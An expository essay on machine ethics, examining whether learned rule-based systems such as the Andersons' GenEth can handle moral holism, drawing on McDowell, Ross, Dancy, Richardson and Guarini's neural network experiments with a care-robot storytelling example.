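The next day, both stories are about Edith, another resident, who fell over at breakfast. Arthur can't stand Edith, and the more foolish she looks, the more he enjoys the story. She will never hear about it. His enjoyment would again be 70 or 30, but if the robot has to tell one of the stories, most people would now prefer the second. (A strict hedonist would disagree.)

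The preferable story scores 40 points higher for enjoyment on the first day and 40 points lower on the second. Any clause that covers the second day must have a bound of -40 or lower, so it also covers a difference of 40 and makes the crueller story preferable too. Scoring enjoyment from 0 to 1,000 would turn 40 into 400 but would not solve the problem.

Adding a separate feature for malice doesn't help on its own. Both of the second day's stories are malicious, so subtracting one malice score from the other gives 0, the same as on the first day. Even if the program recorded malice as a fact about the situation instead of subtracting scores, it would still need a clause that covers -40 and excludes 40 whenever malice is present, which a lower bound can't do.

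Not every case of holism causes this problem. If the robot could keep quiet, it should, no matter how much Arthur would enjoy the stories, and a clause excluding malicious stories would be enough. It can also be easy to express a reason that only stops counting, as harm does in MedEthEx when a refusal is fully autonomous. The Andersons' clauses fail when a consideration switches between counting for an action and counting against it, and the verdict changes with it.

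### McDowell on why rules run out

The philosopher John McDowell has a different argument against reducing ethics to rules. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) starts from the virtuous person, who can reliably tell what a situation requires. A kind person notices that somebody will be upset, but must also notice when the important fact is somebody else's right, since kindness that led to injustice wouldn't be a virtue. McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity rather than separate skills, so nobody can fully have one without the others.

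He also denies that this sensitivity works by weighing. When courage requires someone to face a danger, the danger is "silenced": in that situation it gives the courageous person no reason to leave, rather than a reason that is outweighed by the reasons for staying. This is quite different from having an ethicist score each duty separately and a program compare the scores.

McDowell thinks no one could write down what the virtuous person knows as a code. He argues that anyone who applied such a code mechanically, however subtle it was, would eventually get an answer that seemed wrong even to the person who wrote it. He follows Aristotle, who held that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part.

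McDowell expects readers to resist because they assume that anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule that someone could state. He responds with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and explains, "I'm adding 2 each time." After 1,000 he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Both his earlier numbers and his explanation were compatible with this. So even in arithmetic, having a formula in mind doesn't guarantee how a person will continue.

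The arithmetic argument removes one reason for expecting ethics to have a code, but it doesn't show that ethics lacks one. If it counts against rules at all, it counts against every rule, including "add 2", which is about as codifiable as anything can be. The remaining claim, that exceptions will always turn up, is plausible for an adult's whole moral outlook, which is what McDowell was discussing. It is much less obvious for a decision about whether to remind a patient to take a pill.

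Graff (2024) applies the argument to machines, including GenEth. In one example, a healthcare robot has to decide whether to alert the family of a patient who has refused his medicine. The answer depends on the patient's competence, but also on whether the family is overbearing, and in what way. A designer could add a condition that the family's concern is appropriate, but would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through tone of voice, how often they visit and much else. GenEth learns its rules, but Graff argues that some relevant features will still fall outside its duties or change how much those duties matter.

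Graff draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's point that each friendship and family tie has a unique history. That is true, but it doesn't show that every decision involving such a relationship is unique. This patient's history with his daughter may be unlike any other, but the robot only has to determine whether to phone her, and for that purpose the case may be just like many others. Graff accepts that machines may manage in limited areas of public morality, where such relationships matter less, but eldercare is not obviously one of those areas.

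### Ross: outweighed or gone?

Ross would deny that reasons disappear in the way Dancy describes. On his theory, you would still have a prima facie duty to return the book to the thief, but the library's claim would override it. Ross says that when you break a promise to relieve somebody's distress, you do it because relieving distress is "more of a duty" in the circumstances, even though you still have a prima facie duty to keep the promise.

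One way to choose between the two accounts is to ask whether the losing reason still leaves you with an obligation, such as to explain or apologize. Someone who misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child still owes the friend an explanation, which fits Ross's account. But *Problems for Hard Moral Particularism* describes a case in which you promise to pick up a friend and then discover that he is plotting a terrorist attack in a mall. It is hard to believe that you owe him an apology for not turning up, so Dancy's account seems better here.

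This dispute hardly matters for the Andersons' purposes, because a reason that no longer applies and a reason that is outweighed can lead to the same verdict. They need only Ross's claim that his duties never switch between counting for an action and counting against it. That claim is fairly plausible for duties such as keeping promises, but less so for beneficence if Arthur's enjoyment of Edith's fall counts as a good.

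But while Ross thought people could know the general duties as surely as the axioms of geometry, he did not think they could be as sure which duty weighs most in a particular case. As Wikipedia's *The Right and the Good* summarises his view, they can only consult perception, and because most cases are complex, the result usually falls short of knowledge. According to *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, one studies the situation as fully as one can until one forms a considered opinion.

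Ross's list of duties is short, but it doesn't include the rules for deciding between them, which the Andersons wanted their programs to learn. If he was right that people decide between duties by perception, a learned principle can at best imitate the judgements of people who perceive well, and nobody can say in advance where it will fail to match them.

### Describing the reason more exactly

An ethicist can repair Arthur's case by replacing enjoyment with two features, harmless enjoyment and malicious enjoyment, and giving GenEth a duty to maximise the first and a duty to minimise the second. The preferable story then does better by 40 at maximising harmless enjoyment on the first day, and by 40 at minimising malicious enjoyment on the second. Two clauses, one for each duty and each requiring a difference of at least 1, give the right answer on both days.

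The same approach works for many of the particularists' examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers someone who defends the principle against killing by restating it as "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Particularists reply that even when such a principle gives the right verdict, the particular features of the case, not the principle, make the act right or wrong. That may matter for moral theory, but a care robot needs only the right verdict and a reason people can check.

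The ethicist could always manage with two features, "enjoyment that counts for an action" and "enjoyment that counts against it". These never change direction, but only because their names specify the direction, and somebody still has to sort each pleasure into one or the other. If ten yes-or-no facts about a situation could affect the sorting, there would be 1,024 combinations to sort, and 20 facts would give more than a million. In practice most of the facts probably wouldn't interact, so a short description such as "pleasure at another's misfortune" might cover nearly everything. Holism alone allows a finite list of features but doesn't guarantee a short one.

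Some philosophers include every enabler and defeater in the reason itself, so that the reason to return a book is that you borrowed it, the lender owned it, nobody has released you from returning it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that such large reasons would seldom occur twice, and a program that learns from four or six cases needs reasons that recur.

The American philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a more disciplined version in his 1990 article *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*. His method narrows a general norm by adding who, what, when, why or how. The addition must be relevant to the original norm, and anything that satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the original. For instance, "tell patients the truth" might become "tell patients the truth about their diagnosis unless they have asked not to hear it".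 One justifies a specification by showing that it makes one's norms and judgements fit together better, as in reflective equilibrium. Beauchamp and Childress adopted the idea in later editions of their book.

Richardson's method is more disciplined than GenEth's because it requires a reason why a feature should matter, while GenEth accepts any feature that separates two contradictory cases. But specification only narrows a norm. If "give residents enjoyment" becomes "give residents enjoyment that isn't pleasure at somebody's misfortune", Arthur's malicious enjoyment no longer counts in favour of the crueller story. For it to count against that story, the robot needs a second norm, perhaps one against encouraging contempt. Richardson didn't expect the work to end, since a specified norm still holds only generally and the next hard case may call for another clause.

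### Stating the exceptions

A default rule of the kind that Dyoub and colleagues' programs learn can express the reversal directly:

better(X, Y) ← more_enjoyable(X, Y), not malicious

better(Y, X) ← more_enjoyable(X, Y), malicious

These rules choose the more enjoyable story unless the program can prove malice, in which case they choose the less enjoyable one. Enjoyment can therefore count for a story in one case and against it in another. But this works only if someone has thought to include malice and tells the robot when it is present. Otherwise the robot will choose the story Arthur enjoys more, even when his enjoyment is malicious.

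Philosophers who defend default principles usually mean more by "unless" than that no exception has been found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Holton's proposal that "lying is wrong" means an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", meaning that no other principle supersedes this one in the circumstances. A program that fails to prove an exception hasn't established "that's it", because it would need every principle that might apply. Under Holton's version of particularism, a principle can explain each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all.

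Mark Lance and Margaret Little suggest instead that lying is wrong under normal conditions. Conditions aren't normal in a game where bluffing is part of the fun. The rule against lying has no point there, so nothing has to outweigh the wrongness of the lie. That seems a good description of how people think about bluffing. But it keeps the list of rules short by leaving a robot to make the difficult judgement of whether conditions are normal.

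Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that the list of reasons, enablers and defeaters must be finite. People with practical wisdom can judge a wide range of new cases, and McKeever and Ridge think this is possible only if a finite number of considerations can be reasons and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affect them in regular ways. Critics answer that even wise people may fail in completely new circumstances. Human brains are finite, so whatever enables people to judge moral cases must be finite too, but the list could still be much too long for anyone to read.

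In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), the philosopher Marcello Guarini treats the length of a moral standard as the central question. He calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short enough for people to reason with consciously. Longer standards may still be useful to machines. Guarini notes that the Debian 4.0 operating system has over 200 million lines of code, which he estimates would fill about 1,000 volumes. He cites the Andersons' work in biomedical ethics as producing a surveyable principle, but in a very limited domain. The Andersons wanted machines to justify their actions to the people affected, so they would consider a 1,000-volume principle a failure even if every verdict were right.

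### Guarini's neural networks

Critics asked Dancy how people learn right from wrong if they don't learn principles. In 1999 he suggested that artificial neural networks might show how. A network learns by adjusting the strengths of its many connections until its outputs match the examples, without being given a moral rule.

Guarini (2006) tested the suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, and Wallach (2007) describes the experiment in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*. Guarini trained a network on 22 short cases, such as "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved" (permissible) and "Jack kills Jill; Jack makes lots of money" (impermissible). It then classified 38 new cases fairly well, but it could become biased against one sex unless Jack and Jill did the same things equally often in the training cases.

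The network did worse at reclassification, or revising a verdict on reflection, for instance after noticing that a very similar case got the opposite verdict. Guarini concluded that a network might classify cases non-trivially without principles, but that reclassifying them was "more problematic". According to Wallach, the network also couldn't give reasons for its verdicts, which Guarini thought more developed moral machines would need to do. That was a limit of the small networks of 2006. People can now ask a language model to reconsider a case in light of another and to give its reasons, though those may not be the reasons that produced its answer.

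Guarini later built a larger version, described in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013), with 59 training cases and 267 test cases. In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with a motive or a consequence. The network reads a case one phrase at a time and keeps a record of what it has read so far. It learned much faster when Guarini had it classify each case as it read, instead of only at the end.

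Guarini then looked for signs of what the network had learned. He had trained it to classify letting someone die to be free of an imposed burden as permissible, but killing for the same purpose as impermissible. In an article on analogy, he reports that the network classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible with no motive or consequence given, though it had never been trained on a case with so little detail. When he replaced the killing with a meaningless input and kept the freedom from a burden, the output was "permissible". So killing seemed to count against an action and freedom from a burden in its favour, even when the two occurred together.

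The network's internal representations supported the same conclusion. The network classified one killing to escape a burden as impermissible, but represented it as closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini thought this would be mysterious if the network treated "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole, but would make sense if each part counted separately for or against permissibility. He concluded that the network was best understood as having implicit principles, though nobody had given it any. Each principle specified the direction in which a feature counts, but not how much.

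This is good evidence that a system without stated rules can still learn regularities, but much weaker evidence about morality. Guarini chose the cases, and in those he describes, killing and revenge always count against an action while self-defence and relief from suffering always count for it. Such cases give a network no examples of a reason that counts for an action in one case and against it in another. A test of Dancy's view would have to include cases like Arthur's and check whether the network still learned them.

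Guarini accepts that the direction of some considerations can change, and his example is planning. Planning how to kill bank tellers makes the killing worse, but an army defending its country may plan its killing carefully so that it doesn't get out of hand, and this may make the killing less bad. Killing counts against the action in both cases, but planning strengthens that reason in the first case and may weaken it in the second. The Andersons' clauses can let the importance of killing vary with the circumstances, but planning, like killing, would have to have a constant direction. An ethicist using GenEth would therefore have to divide it into planning to kill people who offer no resistance and planning to keep the killing within limits.
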